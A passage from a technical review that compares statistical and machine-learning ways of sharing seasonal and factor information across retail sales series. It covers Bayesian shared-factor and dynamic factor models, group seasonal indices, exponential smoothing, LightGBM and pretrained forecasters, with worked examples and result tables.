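West coauthored all the studies above, and several involved 84.51° staff. Two master's theses from Erasmus University Rotterdam provide evidence from outside that group, but both are small and neither compares a shared-factor model with an independent dynamic model.

van der Plas (2021), in *Bayesian Lasso for Retail Demand Forecasting*, studied daily sales, transactions and visitor numbers at ten US jewellery stores. One version of the model estimated the effects of weekdays, months and days of the month separately for each store. The other assumed that each store's effects varied around a common set. Both versions pulled small effects towards zero and kept the seasonal pattern constant over time. The comparison therefore tests sharing between stores, without an aggregate model or drifting loadings.

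In the thesis's forecasts for the following month, sharing reduced the arctangent of the percentage error, which stays finite on days with zero sales, by roughly 3% to 4% for all three series. Squared error fell by about 3% for sales, hardly changed for transactions and rose by about 3% for visitor numbers. The visitor series had only about a year of data, compared with about four years for the others, so under the condition, sharing should have helped it most. It had the largest gain in percentage error, but its squared error got worse. The test covered only the last four months of records that ended around April 2020, so the start of the pandemic may have affected the results.

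Beekman (2021), in *A Case Study on the Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used shared factors to forecast wholesale liquor orders in Iowa. A model of total state orders supplied weekday, monthly, holiday and temperature effects to models for individual counties and products. For whiskies in the state's most populous county, the loading on temperature stayed near one, while the loading on holidays roughly doubled. Whisky orders there thus followed the state's response to temperature but had a much stronger holiday pattern.

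The shared-factor models had little more than half the error of ordinary regressions with fixed coefficients. For the best-selling categories, the percentage error one day ahead was 19%, compared with 35% for the regression. For one store's weekly orders of one whiskey, the error was 29%, compared with 54%, on a measure adjusted for weeks without orders.

These large differences are weak evidence about the effect of sharing, because the regressions also lacked coefficients that could change over time. The model of state totals used no shared factor or data from other series, yet it reduced error by an even larger proportion, from 24% with a fixed regression to 10%.

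Beekman also found the framework hard to calibrate. Lowering a discount factor by 0.01, or using ten fewer days of data to set the starting values, could completely change the results. Stores took different lengths of time to reorder after their own sales changed, so Beekman had to analyse large supermarkets separately from small liquor shops. Combining stores with different delays would have blurred the common effects the aggregate model was meant to clarify.

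## What changes if the factor is estimated jointly from all the series?

Berry and West take the shared factor from total sales. Most factor models have no such outside source and infer the factor and the loadings together from the individual series. Each item's sales can then change the estimate of the factor and, through it, every other item's forecast, so information no longer flows in only one direction. The drawbacks are that the factor's scale becomes arbitrary and, in most versions, a long simulation replaces the short nightly update.

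### Factors and loadings learned together

In its simplest form, a dynamic factor model has one equation for each series and one for the factor:

$$y_{i,t} = a_i + \beta_i\,\phi_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad \phi_t = g\,\phi_{t-1} + u_t .$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is a normally distributed measurement, such as the logarithm of a fast-selling item's daily sales, and $a_i$ is its average. The coefficient $g$, between −1 and 1, sets how quickly the factor returns to zero after a shock $u_t$. The errors $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ are independent across series, so two series can move together only because of the factor.

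The covariance matrix of 17 items has 153 separate entries. A single-factor model describes them with only 34 parameters, 17 loadings and 17 error variances, once the forecaster has fixed the factor's variance.

Aguilar and West (2000), in *Bayesian Dynamic Factor Models and Portfolio Allocation*, applied such a model to daily exchange rates. Aguilar Chávez (1998), in *Latent Structure in Bayesian Multivariate Time Series Models*, gives the details for six currencies against the US dollar, with 2,567 daily observations from October 1986 to August 1996. The loadings stay constant while the variances of the factors change. If $\boldsymbol\Lambda$ is the matrix of loadings, $\mathbf{H}_t$ holds the factors' variances and $\boldsymbol\Psi$ the variances of the separate errors, the covariance matrix of the returns is

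$$\boldsymbol\Sigma_t = \boldsymbol\Lambda\mathbf{H}_t\boldsymbol\Lambda' + \boldsymbol\Psi .$$

The factors in this model have a mean of zero every day, whatever happened the day before, so they don't help predict whether a currency will rise. They do help predict how volatile the currencies will be and how closely the currencies will move together, which an investor needs to know to spread risk. A retailer, by contrast, wants a factor mainly for its effect on expected sales.

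*Dynamic Factor Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (Del Negro and Otrok, 2008) lets the loadings drift as well, by the same kind of random step that Berry and West later used for items. Del Negro and Otrok studied quarterly output growth in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2005, with one factor for the world and one for Europe. US sensitivity to the world factor fell sharply in the 1980s, while Japan's fell mostly in the 1970s. A model with constant loadings would have averaged over both changes. They wanted to measure how business cycles had changed, so their results are not evidence about forecast accuracy.

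### Twice the factor, half the loadings

Sales depend on the product of loading and factor, and many pairs of numbers have the same product:

$$0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.24$$
$$0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.24$$

If the forecaster doubles the factor on every day and halves every loading, the model gives the same probability to any set of sales, so more data cannot show which version is right. Reversing the signs of the factor and all the loadings has no effect either, so the factor could equally well measure how quiet the store is instead of how busy. Statisticians call this a failure of identification.

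The usual solution is a rule that selects one version of the factor and its loadings. Del Negro and Otrok fix the initial size of the factor's random steps. Another rule sets one series' loading to one, which puts the factor in that series' units and also fixes its sign.

With two or more factors, a further problem arises because the factors can be mixed. Suppose one factor describes weekend trade and another describes paydays. A model with their sum and difference as factors, and suitably altered loadings, fits the data just as well. Aguilar Chávez prevents this with a triangular pattern of loadings. For two factors it looks like this:

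| Series | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Estimated | 1 |
| All others | Estimated | Estimated |

The first series now equals the first factor plus an average and an error, so the order of the series determines what the factors mean. Aguilar Chávez warns that some simulation methods converge poorly when the first series is only weakly related to the others. A store that listed item F first would tie its factor to a product that sells on one day in eleven.

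Using a separate aggregate model avoids these choices. In Berry and West's model, the weekly effect enters the logarithm of total sales with a coefficient of exactly one. This fixes the factor's scale and sign, as the first series does in the table. The aggregate model has separate terms for price and the yearly pattern, which keep those influences from mixing with the weekly one. The item models can't rescale the factor because no information from them enters the aggregate model.

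Drifting loadings add a subtler ambiguity, because the data would look the same whether every country became more sensitive to world conditions at once or world conditions became more volatile. Del Negro and Otrok assume that the loadings drift independently of one another, so their model attributes any common change to the factor's volatility. Similarly, in Berry and West's design, if every item's weekend peak grew at once, the peak in total sales would grow too, so the factor would become larger and the loadings would end up close to where they started. The loadings might rise for a while first, because the aggregate model revises its weekly pattern more slowly than the Poisson parts of the item models revise their loadings. A retailer can therefore read a lasting rise in one item's loading as a change relative to the other items.

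Even with a rule for the scale, it may be hard to tell from the data whether a factor changed or its loadings did. Zhou, Nakajima and West (2013), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Portfolio Decisions Using Dynamic Dependent Sparse Factor Models*, point out that fluctuating loadings on a nearly constant factor could explain the data's volatility. They therefore choose priors that strongly favour slow-moving loadings.

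### Why a joint model takes so long to update

If the factor were known, estimating each loading would be an ordinary dynamic regression. If the loadings were known, the Kalman filter would estimate the factor. When both are unknown, the standard formulas no longer apply, and West says that such models need computationally intensive methods, including Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC draws a long sequence of possible values, each starting from the one before. The version Del Negro and Otrok use, the Gibbs sampler, repeats four steps:

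1. Draw the coefficients that do not change over time, given the current factor, loadings and volatilities.
2. Draw a new path for the factor over the whole record, given everything else.
3. Draw a new path for each series' loadings, given the new factor.
4. Draw the changing volatilities.

The analysis used 22,000 rounds, discarded the first 2,000 and compared several runs to check that the results had settled. Most of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of series and the length of the record, so a single analysis of 19 countries is manageable.

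Joint estimation makes daily forecasting harder because a new day's sales can revise the loadings and the whole past path of the factor. Berry and West can summarise an item's history in a mean and a variance matrix, but a stored set of MCMC draws has no equally simple update. Suppose a store has 10,000 items, each modelled in two parts, and 1,000 days of history. Running 22,000 MCMC rounds every night would take about 440 billion item-by-day calculations, compared with four million small updates for 200 draws of an external factor. A retailer could run fewer rounds by starting from yesterday's results, but it would have to cut the work by a factor of about 100,000 to match the external method. Count data add to the work because the Poisson and yes/no parts don't allow simple normal draws.

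A retailer could reduce the computation by re-estimating the loadings once a month and updating only the factor each night, although the forecasts would then ignore some of the uncertainty about the loadings. McAlinn, Rockova and Saha (2018), in *Dynamic Sparse Factor Analysis*, replace MCMC with a much faster algorithm that searches for the single most probable set of values. But a retailer that wants the probability of running out of stock also needs to know how uncertain those values are.

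### What the separate series add

Joint estimation can add very little when total sales already show the weekly pattern clearly. Suppose the aggregate model's Saturday effect has a standard error of 0.044, as in the small, noisy aggregate considered earlier. For item B, which sells 9.6 packets a day, that error adds about $9.6 \times 0.044^2$, or 1.9%, to the squared error of a Saturday forecast. In the earlier example with unequal loadings, the separate counts contained 25% more information about the factor than their total did. Using that extra information would reduce the increase from 1.9% to 1.5%. The gain would be even smaller for slower-selling items.

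Joint estimation is far more useful when a factor moves items in opposite directions. Suppose cold weather raises sales of soup and lowers sales of salad, and each group normally sells 300 units a day. On a day when the factor is 0.2, with loadings of 1 and −1, expected sales are 366 units of soup and 246 of salad. The total rises by only 12 units, well within its ordinary variation of about 25. The gap between the groups is 120 units, nearly five times its ordinary variation. A joint model could detect this factor even if nobody had thought to consider the weather, but a model of total sales would not.

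McAlinn and colleagues found such unplanned influences in US economic data from 2001 to 2015. Some factors affected certain series only during a crisis and later spread to other parts of the economy. Their model lets factors appear and disappear by allowing loadings to be practically zero at times. Zhou and colleagues set small loadings to exactly zero and allow correlated factors. In tests on 10 stock indices and 20 currency series, this improved forecasts and portfolio results over standard dynamic factor models. Zero loadings also seem natural for store sales, since few influences affect every product.

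Joint estimation does not identify what a discovered factor represents, however. Aguilar Chávez cautions that such factors may not represent real phenomena, and that some are only a convenient summary of a complicated structure. If the retailer recognises the soup factor as weather, it can use temperature forecasts as a predictor in separate item models and no longer needs joint estimation.

The factor must also be predictable. Suppose the soup factor has a standard deviation of 0.2 and keeps half its value from one day to the next. For an item that sells 3.2 packets a day with a loading of 1, knowing today's factor exactly would reduce the squared error of tomorrow's forecast by about 3%. For a forecast a week ahead, the reduction would be practically zero. A weekly pattern repeats every seven days, so it is useful to a retailer ordering two weeks in advance. A joint model can include such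 a pattern, but the forecaster has to build the seven-day cycle into the factor's equation.

### Item coefficients around a common average

Gamerman and Migon (1993), in *Dynamic Hierarchical Models*, share information by a different route. Each item has its own coefficients, and these vary around a common average that changes over time:

$$\boldsymbol\theta_{i,t} = \boldsymbol\mu_t + \boldsymbol\delta_{i,t}, \qquad \boldsymbol\mu_t = \mathbf{G}_t\boldsymbol\mu_{t-1} + \boldsymbol\omega_t .$$

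The vector $\boldsymbol\mu_t$ could hold the store's average effect for each weekday, and $\boldsymbol\delta_{i,t}$ could hold item $i$'s differences from that average. All the items help estimate the average, and the estimates for items with little data shrink toward it. Because the equation adds the common part instead of multiplying it by a loading, the scale problem doesn't arise.

In the basic model only the average carries forward, but a forecaster who expects lasting differences between items can carry those forward as well. Suppose items' true Saturday effects typically differ from the average by 0.10 on the log scale. After half a year, item A's own estimate has a standard error of 0.21 and item B's has one of 0.063. The weight on an item's own estimate is

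$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + \text{standard error}^2},$$

which is 18% for item A and 72% for item B. If the store's average effect is 0.18 and each item's own sales suggest 0.50, the combined estimate is 0.24 for item A and 0.41 for item B.

Unlike a single loading, a hierarchical model can change the shape of an item's weekly pattern. The lunch product that sells from Monday to Friday could keep its own pattern once it had enough sales to establish it. But the hierarchical model must estimate a difference for every weekday, so if a slow-selling item has an exaggerated version of the store's pattern, a model with a loading would learn that pattern faster. The jewellery-store comparison by van der Plas tested a form of hierarchical sharing and found small, mixed gains.

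With normal errors and known variances, the Kalman filter can update all levels of the hierarchy exactly. For counts, or when the variances are unknown, the forecaster again needs approximation or simulation.

### A common environment for counts

Aktekin, Polson and Soyer (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Count Data*, built a joint model specifically for counts. Item $i$ has a constant rate $\lambda_i$, and on each date a common environment $\eta_t$ multiplies every item's rate:

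$$y_{i,t} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i\,\eta_t).$$

The log of mean sales for series $i$ on day $t$ is $\log\lambda_i + \log\eta_t$, so this is a factor model in which every loading is one. The shared environment $\eta_t$ has a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the rates $\lambda_i$ are known, the day's sales update these parameters to $\alpha + \sum_i y_i$ and $\beta + \sum_i \lambda_i$. Both are then multiplied by a discount factor before the next day, which keeps the mean the same and increases the variance.

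For example, three items have rates of 1, 3 and 6, and the environment's two parameters both start at 90, for a mean of 1. The store then sells 2, 4 and 9 units. The parameters become 105 and 100, so the environment's mean rises to 1.05 and every item's forecast for the next day rises by 5%. The update depends only on the total sales of 15, as in the earlier Poisson example with equal loadings, so a joint model has no advantage here over an aggregate one.

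In practice the rates are unknown. Aktekin and colleagues carry forward a set of simulated values and reweight them as each period's counts arrive, instead of starting again. They applied the method to weekly demand for non-durable consumer goods. It is more realistic for a retailer than a full MCMC analysis because it is faster, but it is also less flexible because the environment changes all items by the same percentage. An item whose weekend peak is half the size of the store's would get a forecast that is too high on Saturdays and too low on quiet days.

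### A factor copula for counts and other data

Zito and Kowal (2025), in *A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series*, object that existing models for multiple counts use one type of distribution for every series. Their dynamic Gaussian factor copula lets each series have its own. A standard factor model describes a set of hidden normal variables $z_{i,t}$, and each observation is the value at the matching percentile of its series' distribution:

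$$y_{i,t} = F_i^{-1}\big(\Phi(z_{i,t})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $F_i$ is the distribution function of series $i$. Lavine and colleagues used a copula to join forecasts from separately updated models, whereas this one links all series and dates in a single model.

The estimation first uses only the order of the values in each series. A month with nine murders must have a higher hidden value than a month with six, but this step does not require the probability of either count. A Gibbs sampler draws the factors, loadings and hidden values subject to this ordering. The percentiles of the hidden values then give the distribution of the counts, so the forecaster does not have to choose a Poisson or any other form.

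Zito and Kowal tested the model on monthly counts of ten types of crime in New South Wales, Australia, from 1995 to 2023. They made forecasts one month ahead, starting in January 2000. They compared the model with a Bayesian vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the previous month's values of all ten, and with joint DGLMs for Poisson or negative binomial counts. The table gives the average absolute error for five of the crime types.

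| Crime | Factor copula | Vector autoregression | Poisson DGLM | Negative binomial DGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 2.2 | 3.2 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Attempted murder | 1.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Manslaughter | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Abduction | 5.4 | 14.1 | 23.9 | 27.2 |
| Blackmail | 11.5 | 5.3 | 37.6 | 19.9 |

The factor copula had the smallest error for nine of the ten crimes, all except blackmail. It also had the best ranked probability score for all ten, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 93% to 99% of the time.

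These margins are large enough to raise doubts about the benchmarks. The vector autoregression's 95% intervals for murder were 438 cases wide on average, compared with 11 for the copula. The DGLMs had a covariance matrix with 55 separate entries to estimate. When Zito and Kowal repeated the test with only three crimes, the benchmarks did much better, while the copula's accuracy stayed about the same. The copula evidently works well with ten series at once. But the test did not include a separate model for each crime, so we can't tell from it how much sharing information improved the forecasts.

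A second test, on 14 quarterly US economic series, gave more mixed results. The copula had the narrowest 95% intervals for every series. It had the best ranked probability score for eight and tied for best on a ninth. It had the lowest squared error for only three, so in this test it improved the description of uncertainty more than the point forecasts.

Several features would make the model hard to use in a store. Its loadings are static, so it can't capture an item gradually becoming a weekend purchase. It has no predictors for price or promotions, and it assumes each series keeps the same long-run distribution. With the default estimate of that distribution, a forecast can never exceed the highest recorded value, which is a drawback before an unusually large promotion. Zito and Kowal set the number of factors at 70% of the number of series, or seven for the crime data, and rely on the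 prior to shrink unneeded factors. The same rule would give 700 factors for 1,000 items. They also re-estimated the model for each forecast date, which is reasonable for monthly data but would require a lot of computation if done every night.

### Other recent joint models

*Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) models the logarithm of each series' expected count as a random walk and places the common factor in the random steps. A shared shock can therefore move several series at once, and its effect lasts because a random walk does not return to its old level. In retail, this would suit a lasting disruption such as a pandemic better than a busy Saturday. The model fixes the factor's scale for identification, and its forecasts come from simulated draws of all the unknowns.

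*Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) extends vector autoregressions to discrete data. *A Dynamic Factor Model for Multivariate Counting Process Data* (2025) applies factors to counting processes, which track the number of events as they occur.

None of the studies discussed here estimates the factor both jointly and from an outside aggregate on the same sales data. Most tests of joint models use data on currencies, economic indicators or crimes, and none includes a model like Berry and West's as a benchmark. For ordinary weekly patterns, the small gain calculated above gives a retailer little reason to accept the extra computation that joint estimation requires. The choice is less clear for a category such as soup and salad, where a common influence can cancel out in the total.

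## How does it compare with group seasonal indices and with models trained across many series?

A retailer can share a seasonal pattern between items using only sums and ratios. A seasonal index is average sales in one season, such as Saturdays, divided by average sales over all seasons, so a Saturday index of 1.40 means sales 40% above the average day. Forecasters have calculated these indices for groups of products since the 1970s, and the shared-factor model is a more elaborate form of the same idea. Retailers can also fit a single large model, such as a neural network, to all items at once. Models of this kind have changed a lot since Berry and West published their model.

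### Two ways to calculate a group index

*Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices* (Boylan, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes two methods for calculating a group seasonal index. Dalhart (1974) proposed averaging the items' own indices, and Withycombe (1989) proposed calculating a single index from the items' total sales. The table uses made-up sales of three items over four weeks.

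| Item | Units sold | Units sold on Saturdays | Average day | Average Saturday | Saturday index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 280 | 56 | 10 | 14 | 1.40 |
| Q | 84 | 14 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| R | 28 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Total | 392 | 78 | 14 | 19.5 | 1.39 |

Dalhart's group index is the average of 1.40, 1.17 and 2.00, which is 1.52. Withycombe's is 1.39. The forecaster multiplies each item's daily average by the group index, so Withycombe's method forecasts 1.39 packets of item R on a Saturday, compared with 2.00 from R's own index.

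Item R's high index comes from only eight packets. If one of them had sold on a weekday instead, R's own index would be 1.75, Dalhart's 1.44 and Withycombe's 1.38. Withycombe's index changes least because each item counts in proportion to its sales.

### When the group index is more accurate

Boylan and colleagues start from a model in which an item's sales equal a constant mean, plus a fixed seasonal effect, plus an independent error with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Suppose the history covers $r$ complete cycles of $q$ seasons each, so a weekly pattern has $q = 7$ and $r$ is the number of weeks. If the forecaster estimates the seasonal effect from the item alone, the expected squared error of a forecast is

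$$\sigma_i^2\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

If the forecaster uses the average effect in a group of $m$ items, it is

$$\sigma_i^2\left(1+\frac{1}{qr}\right) + \frac{q-1}{qr}\,\frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2} + d_i^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the error variance of the group's total and $d_i$ is the difference between the item's seasonal effect and the group's average effect. The group estimate therefore wins when

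$$\frac{q-1}{qr}\left(\sigma_i^2 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{m^2}\right) > d_i^2 .$$

The left side is the noise that grouping removes, and the right side is the error that a mismatch adds, as in the earlier gain condition for copying a store's Saturday effect.

When all items have the same pattern, $d_i$ is zero and only the noise matters. Chen and Boylan (2007), in *Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting*, derived rules for this case, which were more accurate in simulations than using one method for every item. Suppose three items have error variances of 30, 10 and 2. Their total has a variance of 42, so the group estimate has a variance of $42/3^2$, or about 4.7. It is better for the first two items and worse for the third, which would take on noise from the others.

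For Withycombe's index, the rule compares squared coefficients of variation (variance divided by squared mean). For an independent Poisson item, this is one divided by the mean, so the item is always noisier by this measure than a total that includes it. Even item B, the best-selling spaghetti, has a value of about 0.33, compared with 0.05 for an aggregate of 60 packets a day whose variance is three times its mean. On these figures, only a different weekly pattern would justify leaving item B out.

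A forecaster can also reduce noise by shrinking an item's seasonal effect towards zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalised Estimators for Seasonal Forecasting by Combining Grouping with Shrinkage Approaches*, derive the best multiplier for an effect of size $S$:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + \frac{q-1}{qr}\sigma_i^2}.$$

If an item sells 0.9 more packets than usual on Saturdays and its daily error variance is 5, the multiplier is 0.43 after four weeks and 0.79 after 20. In practice, the retailer has to estimate $S$ from the same noisy data. Zhang and colleagues also show that shrinking a group estimate adds almost nothing once the group is large.

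### Tests on real products

Zhang and colleagues summarise the early evidence. Withycombe tested 29 products from three companies and found that the group index lowered squared error for 17 of them and the total error in all six product lines. In 1993, Bunn and Vassilopoulos compared the methods on 54 weekly series and found that both group indices were better than individual ones, and that Withycombe's was the better of the two. Chen and Boylan (2008), in *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*, also found group indices more accurate.

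Boylan and colleagues tested Dalhart's method on monthly sales of 218 lighting products, with four years of history and a fifth year for testing. They compared the company's own seven product groups with seven groups formed by K-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar patterns. The table shows squared error divided by the squared error from individual indices.

| Indices used | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 9 months |
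|---|---|---|---|
| Group, company's groups | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Group, K-means groups | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Group or individual, chosen for each item | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The company's categories worked about as well as the statistical ones, so a retailer can probably start from its existing product hierarchy. The last row needs more caution because Boylan and colleagues seem to have chosen each item's method by its squared error in the test year, which a retailer could not know in advance. However, they report that the theoretical rules selected the better method for a very high percentage of items.

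A 19% reduction in squared error is much larger than the 3% to 6% in the spaghetti study because of the length of the records. Four years contain only four Januaries, so estimating each month's effect separately inflates squared error by 25%. A perfect group estimate would lower the error by about 18%, according to the formulas above. The same calculation gives about 4% for a day-of-week pattern after 20 weeks. A retailer with a few years of data therefore has more to gain from sharing yearly patterns than weekly ones.

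### Fixing the loading at one

The shared-factor model becomes close to Withycombe's method if the forecaster fixes the loading at one and keeps the weekly pattern constant. For a Poisson item with a constant level $\ell_i$ and no price effect, expected sales are

$$\mu_{i,t} = e^{\ell_i + \phi_t} = e^{\ell_i}\,e^{\phi_t}.$$

The term $e^{\phi_t}$ is a seasonal index, apart from a scaling constant that the level absorbs. Over whole weeks, the best-fitting level makes the item's expected total equal its actual total, so the forecast is close to the item's daily average times the group index. It differs slightly because the aggregate model averages the logarithms of sales, and the count mixture model adds one unit on each day with a sale.

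Berry and West say they follow the idea of group indices but replace a constant adjustment with a changing pattern and a full probability distribution. In their spaghetti test, they compared this approach only with independent models, so the test can't show whether the loading, the drift and the uncertainty about the factor improve on a plain group index.

A rough calculation suggests that estimating the loading helps mainly for faster sellers. It reduces expected squared error only if the true loading differs from one by more than the standard error of the estimate. By the earlier figures, that standard error ranges from about 0.1 for item B to 1.2 for item F. Fixing the loading at one would give a lower expected error for item F unless its true loading were below −0.2 or above 2.2. Starting the loading at one and letting it move is a compromise between fixing it and estimating it freely.

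### Exponential smoothing with shared seasons

Exponential smoothing updates a forecast by a fraction of its latest error. In the seasonal version, the level and each seasonal index have their own fraction, called a smoothing parameter:

$$\text{new level} = \text{old level} + \alpha \times \text{error}.$$

*Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series* (Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov, 2023) extends this method to groups of series. The series can share the smoothing parameters, the starting values or the seasonal pattern. For example, a retailer might start every soft drink with the same seasonal indices and then let each drink's indices change separately.

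They tested the method on Walmart sales, added up by department, store and month. This produced 70 series, each 63 months long, and they used 69 of them. The table gives the median absolute error relative to a naive forecast, which repeats the last value.

| History | Series | Separate models | Models with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 months | Seasonal | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| 51 months | Non-seasonal | 1.015 | 1.029 |
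| 24 months | Seasonal | 1.003 | 0.974 |
| 24 months | Non-seasonal | 0.997 | 0.974 |

Sharing seasonal factors lowered forecast error for seasonal series by 3% to 4%. With two years of data, it also raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 88.6% to 97.0%, but the intervals were about six times as wide, so a stock planner would find them hard to use.

The software used a statistical criterion to choose how much to share. In six of the seven seasonal groups, it chose common smoothing parameters and starting indices but let the indices evolve separately. It chose a common pattern throughout in only one group. Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that a permanently common pattern can be too restrictive, a result they discuss further in *A new taxonomy for vector exponential smoothing* (Svetunkov, Chen and Boylan, 2023).

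This is some evidence against the shared-factor design, in which a single loading can scale the common pattern but not change its shape. But department totals include enough sales to estimate separate patterns. Chen and colleagues aggregated the data partly to avoid zeros, so their test does not cover items like A or F, which may never sell enough to establish their own patterns.

### One model for every item

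Machine-learning methods share much more than a seasonal pattern. A global model uses one function for all series:

$$\hat y_{i,t+h} = g(\mathbf{x}_{i,t}, h; \mathbf{w}).$$

The inputs $\mathbf{x}_{i,t}$ include item $i$'s recent sales and planned prices, the calendar and often a label for the item. All items share the parameters $\mathbf{w}$, whereas in a shared-factor model each item has its own coefficients and only the factor is shared.

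Boosted trees are a popular choice for $g$. A decision tree groups past sales records using questions such as "is it Saturday?" and "is the price below its recent peak?", and bases each forecast on the matching group. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A question about Saturday can apply to all items, and later questions can separate items that respond differently. The model can therefore learn, without a separate loading for each day, that a lunch product sells badly at weekends.

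The M5 forecasting competition of 2020 made this approach prominent in retail. Entrants forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart items in ten stores, which gave 30,490 series with many zeros. Tree models, particularly those built with the software LightGBM, dominated the leaderboard, according to *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025). The winner averaged several LightGBM models.

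The M5 competition showed that one model fitted to many sparse series could forecast them very well. The leading entries also used carefully built inputs, flexible price effects and averages of several models, so their accuracy cannot be attributed only to sharing information across series.

Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared models on M5, Ecuador's Favorita grocery chain, a set of breakfast products and six categories from the Chicago chain Dominick's. The models forecast 28 days ahead on daily data and eight weeks ahead on weekly data. Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned two models extensively: LightGBM and a "world model", a neural network that projects a summary of each item forward in time, given the planned prices and promotions. They ran the others largely as supplied, including the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network trained on each data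 set.

The table shows error relative to the typical change from one period to the next, weighted by revenue (by units for Favorita) and averaged over levels from single items to the whole chain.

| Data set | LightGBM | World model | Average of the two | TimesFM with plan | Chronos-Bolt | Temporal Fusion Transformer | Last season's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.658 | 0.982 | 1.184 | 1.155 | 1.146 |
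| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.428 | 0.403 | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.901 | 0.662 |
| Breakfast products | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.469 | 0.482 | 0.722 | 0.571 | 1.038 |
| Dominick's cheese | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.477 | 0.612 | 0.765 | 0.600 | 1.187 |
| Dominick's analgesics | 0.702 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.723 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 1.374 |

TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt are pretrained on a large collection of time series and then used without further fitting. On M5, Chronos-Bolt did worse than repeating last season's sales. TimesFM did much better on the breakfast products, where it had the promotion plan and beat each individual tuned model.

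Iyer and Dabbeeru also trained LightGBM and the world model on several data sets together. This never lowered the overall error by more than 0.003, and it raised LightGBM's error on analgesics by 0.215. Adding more series evidently does not help when they come from other categories or retailers. The comparison does not include LightGBM fitted to each item separately, so it does not measure how much sharing within a data set contributes.

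### Pretrained models that use related series together

Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, has a component that can be switched on and off, which makes the value of sharing easier to see. It divides each series into short blocks of dates and turns each block into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_j$ for series $j$. A step called group attention then combines the series in a group $G$. In simplified form,

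$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i = \sum_{j\in G} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \sum_{j \in G} w_{ij} = 1 .$$

The matrix $\mathbf{V}$ is fixed after training, but the model calculates new weights $w_{ij}$ from each set of histories it receives. In a group of 17 spaghetti items, the forecast for one can draw on all the others, without a separate aggregate model. The model learned to do this mainly from artificial groups of series with known links. *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on the model, suggests that sharing could help most when some histories are short or missing.

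*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) tested a pretrained model of the same name on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. The skill score is the average percentage reduction in error from a seasonal naive forecast. The model scored 11.8 percentage points higher than the best model trained for each task, and 5.2 points higher than the strongest other pretrained model. Switching on group attention accounted for 4.1 points.

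That gain is larger than the effect of sharing alone, because group attention also brings in promotions, holidays and weather. The tasks come from energy, health and economics as well as retail. A test on German consumer prices is closer to the spaghetti comparison. Ansari and colleagues forecast price indices for 110 product groups separately, then jointly within broader categories such as food. The separate forecasts were about as accurate as those from standard statistical methods, while the joint forecasts were clearly better at 3 and 12 months. But monthly price indices are much smoother than daily packet counts, so the gain may not be the same size for slow-selling groceries.

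### No test on the same data

None of these evaluations of exponential smoothing, boosted trees or pretrained models includes a Bayesian shared-factor model, and neither spaghetti preprint includes any of those methods. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested Chronos-Bolt, not the newer Chronos-2. The accuracy figures also use different data, horizons and measures, so a reader cannot use them to rank the approaches.

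LightGBM's strong results on M5 give it a better record on large retail data sets than the shared-factor model. A test on seven spaghetti items is far too small to challenge that record. A shared-factor model could still be useful in combination with other models, because averages of unlike models often do well. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's study, the average of LightGBM and the world model had the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons across data sets and levels of aggregation.

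### Probabilities and days without sales

In a 2021 study of household purchases, Yanchenko and colleagues wrote that machine-learning methods for individual customers generally lack interpretability and probabilistic structure. They acknowledged that some deep-learning models did give probabilities, but objected mainly that users could not interpret or adjust them.

The general claim about probabilities is out of date. Chronos-2 forecasts a set of quantiles, including the 1st and 99th percentiles. Ansari and colleagues found that it was the best calibrated of the models that provide such extreme quantiles in 23 of 24 comparisons. The world model can use a likelihood with one part for whether anything sells and another for how much, much like a dynamic count mixture model.

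A model can have accurate intervals and still forecast the chance of zero sales poorly. Iyer and Dabbeeru built intervals for each model from its past errors, and the 80% intervals for single items in single stores contained 79% of outcomes on average. But the implied chances of zero sales had a mean squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.138 for a forecast that used the item's past share of periods without a sale. Berry and West's model estimates that chance directly, and its forecasts for item A closely matched outcomes. This is an advantage over intervals built from past errors when deciding whether to keep a slow seller on the shelf, although a machine-learning model that estimates the chance directly might do as well.

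To forecast total sales over two weeks from Chronos-2's daily quantiles, a user would need another step, such as a copula, to model the dependence between errors on different days. Berry and West's simulated paths already include this dependence.

### Price effects

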